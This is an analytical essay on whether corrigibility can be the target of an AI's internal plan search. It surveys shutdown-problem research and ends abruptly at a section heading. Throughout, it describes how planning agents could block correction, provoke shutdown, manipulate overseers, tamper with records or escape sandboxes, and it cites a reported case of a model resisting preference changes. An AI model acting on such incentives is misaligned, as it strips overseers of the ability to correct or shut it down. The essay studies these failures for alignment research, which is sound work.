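# Can corrigibility be the target of an AI's internal search over outcomes?

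## Corrigibility, internal search and the question

An AI system is corrigible if the people responsible for it can switch it off, retrain it or give it a new goal, and it neither resists these corrections nor manipulates people to prevent or cause them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that works on the risks of advanced AI, introduced the idea in a 2014 white paper. In the published version, *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) expect that nobody will specify a powerful system's goals correctly at the first attempt, so someone will have to fix them afterwards. But a system that is good at reaching its goals and can foresee the fix will usually achieve those goals better by preventing it.

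The paper describes corrigible behaviour in four parts. The system tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive its overseer (the person or group entitled to correct it; the paper's term is "programmers"). It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break, or at least reports the breakage. It preserves the overseer's ability to correct it even as it modifies itself or builds other systems, so whatever it builds must be corrigible too.

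Soares and colleagues then reduce correction to a single shutdown button so that they can treat it mathematically. They look for a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, under which an agent (1) shuts down when the overseer presses the button, (2) has no incentive to prevent the press, (3) has no incentive to cause the press, (4) builds only successors and sub-agents that also obey shutdown, and (5) otherwise pursues its ordinary goal fully. They found no function that meets all five conditions. Repairing a broken button is part of their broad description but is not one of the five, which matters below. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, reduces the problem to three requirements, that an agent shut down on request, neither prevent nor cause the request, and otherwise act competently. He proves that agents satisfying some innocuous-looking assumptions will often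 try to prevent or cause the press, even when they must give something up to do so.

A simple program stops when someone stops it. These problems arise only with a planner, which can come up with the idea of disabling the button or talking the overseer out of pressing it.

### How an internal search works

An internal search is a process inside a system that proposes plans, predicts their results, scores them and selects one. Route planners and chess engines do this explicitly. How far large trained networks do it is a separate empirical question. Search is also hard to define. *Searching for Search*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, notes that there are clear examples of search but no good account of what they have in common.

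Suppose a household robot has to post a parcel before the post office shuts at five. The search first proposes three plans: taking the main road, cutting through the park, or asking a neighbour for a lift. A world model, the system's knowledge of how things behave, predicts the outcome of each plan. The plan evaluator scores each prediction, here by the probability that the parcel gets posted in time. Selection returns the plan with the highest score, and the robot carries it out.

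The target, or what the search steers toward, is set in the plan evaluator. The rest of the system would work just as well for fetching milk. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online resource for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), gives a reason to keep the parts separate. Two good predictors with the same information converge on the same predictions because there is one reality to check them against. Nothing comparable makes their targets converge, so a better world model does not by itself bring a better target.

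Suppose the owner can now correct the robot by phoning to call it back, and the world model assigns this a probability of 10 per cent. If nobody calls, the robot posts the parcel in time with probability 0.95. Carrying the phone therefore scores 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, while leaving it at home scores 0.95, so selection returns the plan without the phone. The evaluator counts posted parcels and a recall stops the parcel from being posted, so this plan scores higher without any hostility to the owner.

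An obvious repair is to give full marks for an obeyed recall. Carrying the phone then scores 0.955, but dropping the parcel in a puddle under the owner's window, which makes a recall practically certain, scores close to 1. Soares and colleagues prove both halves of this for a utility function that switches over when the overseer presses the button. If the agent gets too little for shutting down, it will pay a cost to make the press less likely; if it gets too much, it will pay a cost to make the press more likely. A recall worth exactly 0.95 would balance the two, until a traffic jam cuts the odds of delivery to 0.6 and the puddle looks good again. (The same authors' indifference method recalculates the balance as prospects change, at a price of its own.)

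Adding a penalty for leaving the phone behind doesn't help much either, because the search can still find other ways to be unreachable, such as a flat battery or a route through a tunnel. Soares and colleagues reject penalties for this reason, and their objection holds even when the search finds nothing, since "any code that runs the search seems dangerous". They ask for a system that has nothing to gain from looking for a way around the overseer, which is a requirement on the target of the search.

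### Replacing the target

If the target sits in one place, an engineer might be able to replace it. Wentworth (2022), in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes this for trained networks under the slogan "just retarget the search". He assumes very good interpretability tools, which read a network's internal workings. The engineer uses them to identify the network's internal concept for whatever the overseer wants pursued, then the search process, and rewires the search to aim at that concept. Corrigibility is one of his candidate targets, along with human values, the user's intention and imitation of humans.

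The plan rests on two assumptions. The network must contain concepts that match human ones closely enough to serve as targets, which Wentworth calls natural abstractions, and it must contain a search that accepts a new target. If both hold, the method removes the inner alignment problem, the risk that training produces a network that pursues something other than what its trainers rewarded. The method doesn't determine which target to choose. Wentworth would not trust it on a superintelligence, since a slightly wrong target could be fatal, and he would like a target that fails gracefully.

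Corrigibility has an unusual advantage as a target for an AI's internal search. A system aimed at a slightly wrong version of human values may defend the error, whereas one aimed at accepting correction would let the overseer try again. But a plan evaluator can only use a target it can score from a predicted plan. It can score "posted by five", and the question here is whether it can also score "accepts correction". If it can't, Wentworth's engineer could have perfect tools and still have no suitable target to install.

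Commenters on the post doubted that the rest of the machinery is as neutral as the proposal requires. One argued that search takes a lot of compute, so a trained network might compare only ten plans and use most of its intelligence in choosing which ten. Another pointed to the chess engine Stockfish, whose speed depends on heuristics specific to winning; someone who wanted it to maximise its number of pawns would have to throw away its endgame tables. Wentworth replied that general methods can generate heuristics for many goals (ignoring the walls of a maze, for example, gives straight-line distance as a guide). He added that a search calls itself on sub-problems and only the outermost search needs the new target, so the robot's search for a way across the park can stay as it is. The objection still has some force for corrigibility. A plan generator shaped by years of parcel delivery could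 keep producing plans that leave the phone at home, and the new evaluator would have to recognise every one of them as incorrigible.

### The anti-naturality claim

Yudkowsky thinks corrigibility is a poor fit as the target of an AI's internal search over outcomes, and calls it "anti-natural". In *“Intelligent” (Usually) Implies “Incorrigible”*, another of the book's online resources, he and Soares write that corrigibility "actively runs counter to the kinds of machinery that underlie powerful domain-general intelligence".

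Yudkowsky and Soares argue partly from a familiar point about goals, that a system pursuing almost any target does better if nobody changes the target or shuts the system down. Their more distinctive argument is that solving a hard problem means finding strategies nobody anticipated and getting around obstacles, and a planner can treat a programmer's safeguard as another obstacle. Training a system to solve such problems better, they argue, also trains it to get around safeguards. Developers can try to build in exceptions where the system suspends its problem-solving because someone is correcting it, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect these exceptions to be fragile. They conclude that pushing for high capability and high corrigibility together will probably break one or both.

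They also cite experience with toy models. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, from the same collection, describes years of attempts to specify an agent that switches from one utility function to another when a button is pressed, and leaves the button alone until then. Workshops with strong mathematicians produced no really good idea. The authors now regret framing the problem around shutdown, because the difficulty is wider. The button carries one bit of information from the overseer into the agent's preferences, and even that one bit gives the agent something to block, provoke or work around. They take this as a sign that easy correction is "unnatural to the deep structures of planning", though they concede that the field has spent very little effort on the problem compared with, say, string theory.

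So the claim is that this is difficult, not that it is impossible. The argument from goals covers "almost any" target, so it cannot settle the case of a target chosen because correction does not interfere with it. The failed toy models are better evidence about such a target, though they show only that particular formulas failed.

When *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reprinted these pages on LessWrong in September 2025, several commenters criticised the argument's foundations. One called reasoning from von Neumann–Morgenstern rationality a dead end. On this standard theory, a consistent agent acts as if it maximised the expected value of a utility function. The commenter said that animals, companies and language models all fit the theory badly, partly because computation uses energy, which the theory leaves out. Another objected to how Yudkowsky and Soares use a 2024 experiment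 in which the model Claude 3 Opus resisted changes to its preferences. They present the result as something they had long predicted, but a follow-up study found models of about equal ability that did not behave that way.

Both objections have some merit, but the standard theory best describes systems that score plans and choose the one with the highest score. The complaint about von Neumann and Morgenstern is therefore mostly relevant to whether trained systems work this way, and the difficulty remains for any that do.

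*Hard problem of corrigibility*, an older entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of alignment, offers a more hopeful view. It suggests that corrigibility might have a compact core, in which an agent reasons as if it were incomplete and an outside force were trying to finish it and correct its errors. Unlike human values, which are full of detail that only humans would care about, this core, if it exists, would be the same for aliens building their own AI. That would make it attractive to write into a plan evaluator, but nobody has turned the description into a way to score plans.

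### Where corrigibility could go

The robot's errand shows the options. Four are kinds of target, and the last is a restriction on the search.

| Kind | What it depends on | The robot's errand |
|---|---|---|
| Final-state target | How the world is at or after the end of the plan | At five o'clock the parcel is posted and the phone works |
| History target | The whole sequence of states and actions | The robot carried the phone throughout and turned back at any call |
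| Counterfactual target | The plan's result compared with what would have happened under a different action, event or policy | The robot's plan made a recall neither more nor less likely than if it had stood still |
| Relational target | The overseer's preferences or power | The owner could have stopped the errand at any point had she wished to |
| Process constraint | Which plans the system may consider or carry out, whatever their results | No plan that leaves the phone behind reaches the evaluator |

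A single design can combine different kinds of target. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) scores an assistant with five separate functions, weighted so that safety outranks the task. The function with the most weight gives +1 for waiting for a human's approval and −1 for acting without it or for switching itself off. It is a history target because it scores the action regardless of the result. Another function compares the state of the off switch with what it would have been had the assistant done nothing. Nayebi proves that this combined target works in a one-round game, where the best policy always waits, keeps the switch working and tells the truth.

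Training such a target into a network is a separate problem. Nayebi's assistant has its values hard-coded. He proves that when a system has learned the scores with some error, the probability of a safety failure in one round grows at most in proportion to the error, but his bound uses the largest error over every possible history. Training cannot check every history, and the worry is about the ones it never produced. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the general point with arithmetic. Someone who understands addition can design training examples for it and test whether a network has learned it, but someone with only a handful of sums can do neither. Even with a perfect definition, gradient descent (which adjusts a network's parameters bit by bit to reduce its errors) may settle on a proxy that matches corrigibility in training and diverges from it later.

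Wentworth's method would remove the need for the network to learn a target, but it works only if the network already contains the right concept and people can find it. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher who proposes making corrigibility an AI's only target, told Robert Wiblin in an interview recorded in October 2025 that essentially no empirical work had followed up his proposal. A target can therefore fail because nobody can write it down or because nobody can get it into a network. Evidence about one kind of failure is of little use in judging the other.

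### Four conditions for a target

The 2015 desiderata and the broader description around them yield four conditions for a proposed target:

1. It gives the search no incentive to block correction. The robot does not leave the phone at home.
2. It gives no incentive to provoke correction either, so the parcel stays out of the puddle.
3. It gives some reason to keep the channel for correction working, in the system and in anything the system builds. The robot charges the phone, and a second robot that it sends in its place carries one too.
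4. It still allows useful work, and parcels get posted.

*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* offers a useful check for whether an agent blocks or provokes shutdown. The agent is given chances to spend resources on getting the button pushed or on keeping it from being pushed, and it passes if it turns them all down. But an agent can pass because it is indifferent to shutdown altogether, and a robot that is indifferent to recalls has no reason to charge the phone that receives them. This is why there is a separate condition on upkeep, which also covers the repair duty that the five desiderata left out.

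The more time and effort an agent spends preserving its own shutdown behaviour, the less it has for useful work. Soares and colleagues ask how much it should spend, and they have no answer. An agent with no limit could use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down if asked.

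## Targets that rank only the final state of the world

A final-state target scores a plan by the state of the world when the plan ends. Much ordinary planning works this way. For example, a robot sent to post a parcel by five gets full marks for doing so, whichever street it takes. In *Corrigibility Can Be VNM-Incoherent* (2021), the alignment researcher Alex Turner, who posts on LessWrong as TurnTrout, tested whether such a target can make an agent corrigible, using a model small enough to check by hand. He started from Yudkowsky's remark that corrigibility is anti-natural, for which Turner had found no formal analysis. "VNM" refers to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility.

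### Ten steps and three places

The agent acts for ten time steps and receives a reward only at the last one, based on where it is then. It can be in one of three places, A, B or C, and starts in B. At each step it can move left, move right, do nothing, or take a fourth action called "disable".

The overseer is about to correct the agent. If the agent takes any of the first three actions, it is corrected and then follows a fixed policy that leads to A. If it chooses "disable" immediately, it is never corrected and can move freely between A, B and C until time runs out. The agent knows all this, including that it will no longer choose its actions after a correction. TurnTrout assumes this to avoid the harder question of how an agent should reason about changes to its own mind.

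He then calls an agent weakly corrigible to a correction if at least one of its optimal policies avoids "disable", and strictly corrigible if all of them do. A weakly corrigible agent may be indifferent between disabling the correction and allowing it, so an overseer would want strict corrigibility.

Write R(A) for the reward of finishing in A, and likewise for B and C. An agent that accepts the correction ends in A and gets R(A). An agent that disables it can go wherever it likes, so it gets the largest of the three rewards. Strict corrigibility therefore requires

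R(A) > max(R(A), R(B), R(C)).

No choice of numbers satisfies this, because the maximum on the right is always at least R(A). An agent that has escaped the correction can still reach A on its own, so it never gains anything by accepting the correction.

Weak corrigibility needs only "at least as large as" in place of "larger than". That holds exactly when A is already a best place to finish, or as TurnTrout puts it, when the agent already wanted to go where the overseer is sending it. But the reason for wanting a corrigible agent is that the overseer doesn't yet know where she will want to send it. She needs it to accept a correction to A, to B or to C, and this gives three requirements:

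- R(A) ≥ max(R(A), R(B), R(C))
- R(B) ≥ max(R(A), R(B), R(C))
- R(C) ≥ max(R(A), R(B), R(C))

All three hold only if R(A) = R(B) = R(C). The reward is then constant, so the agent has no preference among final states. It has no reason to post parcels unless forced to, so it fails the condition that a corrigible agent should still do useful work. It might also press "disable" for no reason.

TurnTrout also calculates how few reward functions allow even a single correction. Suppose three different rewards are assigned to A, B and C in every possible order. A gets the highest reward in a third of the orders, so at most a third of these reward functions allow a correction to A, and then only because accepting the correction ties with disabling it. If the reward can also depend on whether the agent disabled the correction, there are four possible results (A after a correction, or A, B or C after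 disabling it), and accepting is strictly best in at most a quarter of the orders. With n places, the bounds are 1/n and 1/(n + 1), so they shrink as the number of places grows. These fractions measure how rare corrigible reward functions are if every assignment of rewards is equally likely. They are a poor guide to how likely an engineer is to find one, because people don't choose goals at random.

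TurnTrout says the model's most important simplification is its assumption that nothing the agent does affects which correction the overseer chooses. If the agent's behaviour does affect the choice, some available correction may suit its original goal, and the more varied the available corrections are, the less the agent gains from avoiding correction. In the extreme case, it never needs the "disable" action, because it can behave in whatever way gets the overseer to "correct" it towards the outcome it already wanted. TurnTrout suspects that manipulating people into convenient corrections during training may be useful for a wide range of goals, much as self-preservation is.

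### Rewarding the corrected states

So far the score has depended only on the place, but it could also depend on whether the overseer corrected the agent or the agent disabled the correction. If the evaluator scores every corrected state above every disabled one, the agent accepts a correction to A, B or C, so strict corrigibility to all three becomes possible.

TurnTrout then changes the environment so that the overseer has no plans to correct the agent, but the agent can persuade her to. An agent that ranks corrected states highest will persuade her.

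A ranking of final states stays the same whatever situation the agent is in. If states in which the agent was corrected rank equal to their counterparts in which correction was disabled, the agent has no reason to accept correction. If they rank higher, it has a reason to seek correction out. An overseer who wants the agent to accept correction without seeking it therefore wants preferences that change with the circumstances, which no fixed ranking of final states can provide.

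In a simpler example from the comments, an agent in a hallway should head for the right-hand end when a switch reads R and the left-hand end when it reads L. If the overseer keeps flipping the switch, the agent passes the same spot in both directions, and no score based only on position can make both directions an improvement. The score could also include the switch setting, giving full marks for standing at whichever end the switch indicates. But then an agent one step from the left-hand end, with the switch at R and no time to cross the hallway, does best by getting the overseer to flip the switch.

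### A missing status

One commenter thought that TurnTrout's agent misbehaved only because the model gave it no alternative. Every final state in the model is either "corrected" or "disabled". The model omits states in which the overseer never corrected the agent and the switch still works, which should be the usual outcome with a well-behaved agent. The commenter proposed adding this third status and ranking the disabled states below everything else. The agent could then avoid the disabled states without trying to get itself corrected.

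To see how much this helps, suppose that finishing in A is worth 1, in C 0.5 and in B 0, and that disabling the switch subtracts 2.

| Place at the end | Switch intact, no correction | Corrected | Switch disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Suppose the overseer is about to send the agent to B. Accepting scores 0 and disabling the switch scores −1 at best, so the agent leaves the switch alone. The penalty for disabling is larger than the gap between the best and worst places, so the new status keeps the agent from disabling the switch whatever the correction is.

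But the agent can also try to persuade the overseer to drop the correction. If it succeeds, it can walk to A with the switch intact and score 1 instead of 0. It would give up anything less than 1 point to do this, which fits the pattern in Thornley's theorems, where agents try to influence the button even when they have to give something up.

The designer might respond by scoring every corrected state at 1, regardless of place. The agent then gains nothing by talking the overseer out of a correction, since it can score at most 1 without one. But if a door jams and the agent can reach only C without a correction, it scores 0.5 uncorrected and 1 corrected, so it seeks a correction. Lowering the score of corrected states to 0.5 removes that incentive while the door is jammed. Once somebody frees the door, the agent can again score 1 by talking the overseer out of her correction, but only 0.5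 by accepting it.

A target removes both incentives only if it scores "corrected, in B" at exactly what the agent could have got without the correction. That is 1 with the door open and 0.5 with the door jammed. But the final state is the same in both cases, so a final-state target can give it only one score.

A designer could add a record of which places were within reach to the final state, and make the score depend on it. The agent would then have a reason to tamper with the record. If the door is jammed and a correction is coming, the agent can raise its score from 0.5 to 1 by falsely recording that the door was open.

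The commenter's own proposal gives the agent a reward at the moment of correction, instead of assigning fixed scores to the corrected states. The reward equals the difference between the most the agent could have obtained before the correction and the most it can obtain afterwards, so it adjusts when the door jams. This is a form of utility indifference, and it depends on more than the final state. TurnTrout replied that manipulation still ties for the best option under this proposal, so the agent is not strictly corrigible.

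A target that ranks only final states can't distinguish between plans that end the same way, as the commenter had already conceded with an example. In it, the overseer is going to change her mind and correct the agent at the second time step anyway. The agent could instead manipulate her into doing so at the first step and erase her memory of the manipulation, leaving the same final state. Both plans score equally, so the agent picks between them at random and is sometimes manipulative. Similarly, an agent that cuts the switch at step one and repairs it at step nine finishes with the switch intact, so the target can reward the overseer's being in control at the end but not her remaining in control throughout.

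### How far the result reaches

One reader thought the title was too weak and suggested replacing "can" with "never". TurnTrout kept "can" because he had proved the result only for one small environment. But the first inequality depends on few of that environment's details. It fails wherever disabling correction carries no penalty and an agent that has escaped correction can still reach the place where correction would have sent it.

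The proof depends much more on the restriction to final states. Koen Holtman, who has designed corrigible agents, argued in a comment on TurnTrout's post that the proof works if the reward depends only on the last state but fails if it can depend on the whole trajectory. "Outcome" in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory can mean either. Holtman reads the model as showing that a utility function over final states is not always enough to make an agent corrigible, and that a designer will often have to score the trajectory too, perhaps including particular actions.

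Holtman is right about this. The contradiction arises because R(A) appears on both sides of the inequality, once for reaching A through a correction and once for reaching it after disabling the switch. A score that can differ between the two routes avoids the contradiction. TurnTrout had partly noticed this. He found that adding the agent's last action to the score changed nothing, but that rewards spread over all ten steps would let a designer penalise "disable" wherever the agent used it. He dismissed this as a "hacky prohibition" rather than a deep solution. Holtman answered that TurnTrout had in effect proved that such prohibitions may be necessary, because corrigibility is a preference about an agent's methods, not about the final state it reaches. TurnTrout also discusses attainable utility preservation, which he thinks gives a limited form of corrigibility but is not a solution. This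 method, too, does not rank only final states, since it scores actions against what would have happened had the agent done nothing.

Holtman also doubted that the result bears much on Yudkowsky's claim. The theory's axioms constrain behaviour only weakly, whereas Yudkowsky seems to use "coherence" for a much stronger property that nearly always brings a drive for self-preservation with it. So the proof rules out one family of targets but neither confirms nor refutes anti-naturality.

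In May 2023 TurnTrout added a warning that the post treats reward functions as though they specified an agent's goals, which he had come to regard as a serious misconception about how AI works. He now says that a reward in training often acts more like a setting for how strongly each example changes the network. The reward shapes the network, but the network need not end up pursuing it.

His fractions may therefore not predict what trained systems will do. Two-thirds of reward functions favor resisting a given correction, but a system trained with one of them may have learned no goal of that form. The inequalities are safer to use if R stands for the score given by a plan evaluator inside the system. An internal search picks the plan with the highest score, however the evaluator arose, so an evaluator that scores only final states will lead to the same contradiction.

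### Shutdown as the desired end

In all these examples, the agent prefers some other outcome to being shut down. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) instead propose AIs whose only final goal is their own shutdown. Such a system has no reason to block its off switch, and would even keep the switch working.

An AI whose goal is to be shut down would press the switch at once and do nothing useful, so the proposal adds an "unfriendly environment", in which the AI cannot reach shutdown by itself. The overseer might lock the button in a safe that the AI could open only by breaking its cryptographic codes, and offer to open it once the AI completes its tasks. An AI that cannot hack will do the tasks. An AI that learns to hack will open the safe and switch itself off, so the goal also serves as a tripwire for dangerous capabilities. For an AI that should stay off the internet,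 the overseer could post the shutdown procedure on a website, so that the AI would shut itself down if it got online.

Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing. One could define it as computing below some threshold, and train the AI by rewarding it whenever it presses a button. They also expect the goal of shutting down to avoid a problem they call entrenchment. An AI with the goal of making a thousand paperclips can never be completely certain that it has succeeded, so it may keep counting them or making spares, using more and more resources. An AI that has shut down can't keep checking or taking precautions. It is also unlikely to believe wrongly that it has shut down, since, as Descartes observed, anything that is thinking can be sure that it exists. Any dangerous precautions would have to come before the attempt to shut down, and Goldstein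 and Robinson think a straightforward attempt would usually be more reliable than first trying to disempower humanity.

The main objection comes from Soares and colleagues, who rejected agents of this kind because such agents would manipulate people into shutting them down. A parcel robot whose goal is to be shut down has the same reason to use the puddle as one that gets full marks for a recall. Worse, people tend to switch a machine off when it does something alarming, which gives the robot a reason to frighten them. Goldstein and Robinson accept that an AI might behave in annoying or dangerous ways to get itself shut down, and that one able to hack might use that skill to scare people.

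They treat this as a problem of designing the AI's environment. If an AI that should be making cute pictures of animals starts producing disturbing ones, its owners shut it down, learn from the episode and build the next version so that misbehaviour is rewarded less than obedience. One way to do this is a "slow shutdown", which cuts the AI's computing power until it can no longer manipulate anyone but does not quite turn it off. An AI that expected this would do better to make the cute pictures. They say a critic would have to show that no effective unfriendly environment is possible to refute the proposal. They doubt this would be easy to show, though they are less sure about superintelligent systems.

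The reply works well when the provocation is a disturbing picture. It is weaker when the provocation does lasting damage, because the owners cannot then just try again. An AI looking for the quickest route to the off switch also has no reason of its own to choose a harmless one. The slow shutdown depends, too, on the owners noticing the manipulation. Even where the reply works, it is a limited defense of corrigibility as a target, because the target itself creates the incentive to provoke shutdown and the environment has to keep that incentive in check.

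Goldstein and Robinson also discuss the cost of owning a machine that keeps getting itself switched off, which they call a safety tax. They worry that some firms would avoid it by building something more dangerous. They suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs while developing and testing the training process, then building AIs with ordinary goals for deployment. As they acknowledge, the deployed systems would no longer have the tripwire. These systems would also have the usual reasons for avoiding shutdown.

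A further weakness, which Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge, is that a shutdown-seeking AI may resist attempts to remove its shutdown goal, since without that goal it is less likely to shut down. They present the proposal as an approach to safety that "does not require corrigibility". That description is fair, because corrigibility includes accepting a new goal as well as accepting shutdown, and this AI has the usual reason to refuse a new goal.

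A shutdown-seeking AI may also build other AIs. If its owners will shut it down only after it has made enough paperclips, it could create assistants that specialise in parts of the work and don't seek shutdown themselves. Goldstein and Robinson expect it to be as wary of unpredictable assistants as humans are of unpredictable AIs, and so to make them shutdown-seeking as well. But it has reason to care about their safety only until its own shutdown, because what they do afterwards doesn't affect its score.

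Training might also fail to instil the goal of shutting down. An AI rewarded for pressing its shutdown button may come to value pressing the button, and then disconnect it so that it can press it without shutting down. Or it may learn to maximise its number of shutdowns, which requires someone to keep turning it back on. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that confuses what is rewarding with what merely leads to reward. An agent trained towards shutdown that made this mistake could start to value the steps towards shutdown for their own sake, and it would then have a reason to stay on, because it could collect more of that value by never shutting down.

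### Shutdown first, work second

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops the idea with two goals. The AI's primary goal is to shut down, and if it fails at that, its secondary goal is to be helpful. It runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are barriers between a program and the rest of the world. The outer one is as strong as its builders can make it. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that an AI with any worrying ability can break out, and a simple, fast off button sits just outside it.

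If the builders worry about manipulation, for instance, they can require the AI to solve puzzles about what other people are thinking to get out of the inner sandbox. These puzzles are easier than manipulating an actual person. An AI strong enough to get out turns itself off, while one that is too weak settles for being helpful.

Conitzer sketches a proof that this could prevent dangerous AI altogether, and the assumptions are the interesting part. Describe an AI by a list of numbers, one for each of its capabilities. For every dangerous list, suppose that:

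- some strictly lower list is enough to escape the inner sandbox;
- developers will test an AI that falls between the two before they try anything stronger;
- that AI will escape and press the button immediately;
- the developers will then stop building stronger AIs.

Under Conitzer's assumptions, no dangerous AI gets built, because a weaker one would have shut itself down first and ended the programme. Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and offers the proof as a guide to what could go wrong. The last assumption depends more on people than on the AI. If a product keeps turning itself off, its developers will be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and carry on, and after a few rounds of this the valve no longer protects anyone. Conitzer also worries about an AI that stays in the inner sandbox for years, becomes indispensable, and then works out how to switch itself off. He would therefore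 prefer puzzles that an AI either solves immediately or never solves.

The third assumption bears on final-state targets. An AI that scores only whether it is off at the end has no reason to prefer pressing the button to blowing up the world, which would also turn it off. It might first create other powerful AIs to make sure that it stays off, or delay shutdown while it rearranges the world to make shutdown more certain. Conitzer's remedy is to require the AI to shut down quickly and gracefully, with little effect on the world, and to give it the goal of turning itself off by pressing the button. Measuring its effect on the world requires something to compare the final state with, while "quickly" and "by pressing the button" describe what the AI does before the final state.

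## Targets that rank whole histories

A history target can penalise an agent for cutting its off switch, even if the agent repairs the switch before the end. In 2021 Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued that corrigibility needs a target of this kind. His example of a goal about distant future states is "The humans will ultimately wind up in control", which a planner could satisfy by disempowering everyone now and handing power back later. His alternative, "The humans will remain in control", excludes that plan, which a ranking of distant future states can't do because people end up in control anyway.

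Byrnes thinks people routinely use concepts that span a stretch of time. Going to a football game, for example, includes the journey, the match and what one expects to happen afterwards, and people don't think of it as a fact about the world at a single moment. He sketched an AI that scores each plan on whether there will eventually be lots of paperclips and on whether the humans will remain in control, then combines the two scores.

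The second score would also give the AI a reason to stay corrigible. A plan to rewrite itself to resist correction, or to build a successor that did, would score badly because it would involve people losing control. Byrnes concedes that the AI might do either by accident. He also expects it to make fewer paperclips than one that cares only about paperclips.

How the scores are combined matters a lot. Byrnes suggests a weighted average as one possibility, but this would let the AI trade control for paperclips. With equal weights, a plan that scores 0.9 for paperclips and 0.5 for control beats one that scores 0.4 and 0.9. Nayebi's assistant avoids this because its weights always put safety ahead of the task.

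### A utility function for any behaviour

Once a utility function can score whole histories, it is easy to write one that makes corrigible behaviour optimal. In fact it is too easy, as Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, showed in 2018. Take any policy, meaning a rule that gives an action for every possible history so far. For a history h and an action a, define

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

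An agent that follows the policy collects 1 at every step, and an agent that departs from it collects less. So the policy is optimal for U, whatever the policy is. The research group AI Impacts applies the same idea to past behaviour in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, arguing that whatever an agent has done, it could have a utility function that rates that history above all others.

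Shah's construction assumes that the run never ends. A commenter pointed out that if it can end, an agent might depart from the policy to keep the run going and collect more points later. Suppose the policy is to shut down on request, a run can last ten steps, and the overseer asks for shutdown at step three. An obedient agent collects 3 points and stops. An agent that ignores her until she gives up loses the point for step three, then follows the policy for seven more steps and finishes with 9. The commenter's fix is to award no points after the first departure, which leaves the disobedient agent with 2.

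So corrigibility can be written as a utility function, but a designer learns almost nothing from this, because the same method also produces a function for an agent that disables its switch at the first opportunity, or for a robot that only twitches, one of Shah's examples. To write down U for a corrigible agent, she would need to know what such an agent does after every possible history, which is what she wanted to use the utility function to work out. An evaluator built this way would only look up the right action, so the search would be redundant. The list would also be very long. TurnTrout's final-state target needed three numbers, but his four actions can form 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, different sequences over ten steps.

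A useful history target must therefore be compact, and the designer must be able to state it without referring to a finished corrigible policy.

Shah was arguing against a different claim, that a sufficiently intelligent agent must pursue goals because it would otherwise be incoherent. In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky described a diner who repeatedly pays a cent to swap a pineapple pizza for a mushroom one and another cent to swap back. The diner is wasting money if he cares about which pizza he ends up with. But Byrnes imagines a diner who does this because he enjoys making the waiter run back and forth, which makes it cheap entertainment. An observer can't tell from the behaviour alone which kind of diner he is.

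AIs may still be under pressure to care about results. AI Impacts, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, restates Shah's argument but disputes his conclusion. A critic in the comments on Shah's post argued that training would remove a preference for going round in circles, because reinforcement learning usually grades later outcomes. Another commenter agreed that this is a good reason to expect AIs to care about outcomes, but pointed out that the reason comes from training, not coherence. This is a practical problem for history targets, because although a capable agent could have one, training that grades only results wouldn't push it to acquire one.

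### Logbooks, physics and school days

One reader of Byrnes's proposal doubted that states and histories are so different, because states contain records. In a world with a logbook that records every event as it happens, a preference about the book's contents in the far future is also a preference about everything that happens before then. The real world is full of records too, and the reader thought it impossible to alter them all consistently without anyone noticing.

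Byrnes answered with two extreme cases. If the agent can hack the logbook, it will, just as the agent with the jammed door had reason to falsify its record. If nobody can hack the logbook, the agent behaves as if it cared about history, and Byrnes thinks it is more helpful to say that it does. In that case, the logbook is how its designers gave it a history target. Most real records fall between these extremes, so an agent that cares about them has to judge whether forging them is harder than behaving well.

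Byrnes himself raised a more general version of the objection. The laws of physics are reversible in time, so the exact state of the world at midnight on 1 January 2050 determines everything that led up to it. Formally, then, a ranking of such states is equivalent to a ranking of histories up to that date. Byrnes calls this an irrelevant technicality. A preference for telling the truth right now would turn into an unfathomably complicated preference about the arrangement of atoms in 2050. He therefore doesn't claim that no utility function over future states could make an AI corrigible, only that there may be none that anyone could realistically define. (TurnTrout's proof is unaffected, because the places in his basic model hold no trace of the route.)

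The same reader argued that what counts as one state depends on the time scale. A pupil who loves history class may treat the whole lesson as a state she wants to reach, while one who likes her breaks spread evenly cares about the order of the day's events. Within the lesson, the whole Iron Age might be a single state. The reader suggested talking about "outcomes" instead of states. An outcome could include some of what happens along the way, and the reader saw no reason why it couldn't include corrigibility.

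Byrnes wasn't sure what this meant, and suggested it was a matter of degree. An agent that optimises how the world will be in ten years will seek power almost whatever it wants. An agent that optimises the next five seconds, and gets new preferences every five seconds, will seek power much less. One that cares only about what it is doing right now won't look like a goal-seeker. The reader replied that the five-second agent hardly seems to have preferences, but Byrnes meant preferences as an ingredient in a planning algorithm, not as something an observer infers from behaviour.

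This is also the best answer to Shah's result where an AI has an internal search. An observer can fit some utility function to any behaviour, but what the plan evaluator scores is a fact about the system. The time scale is still an open question. Anyone who writes "remain" into an evaluator has to decide, for example, whether the parcel robot's owner has remained in control if the robot loses its phone signal for ten seconds in a tunnel.

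### What MIRI had assumed

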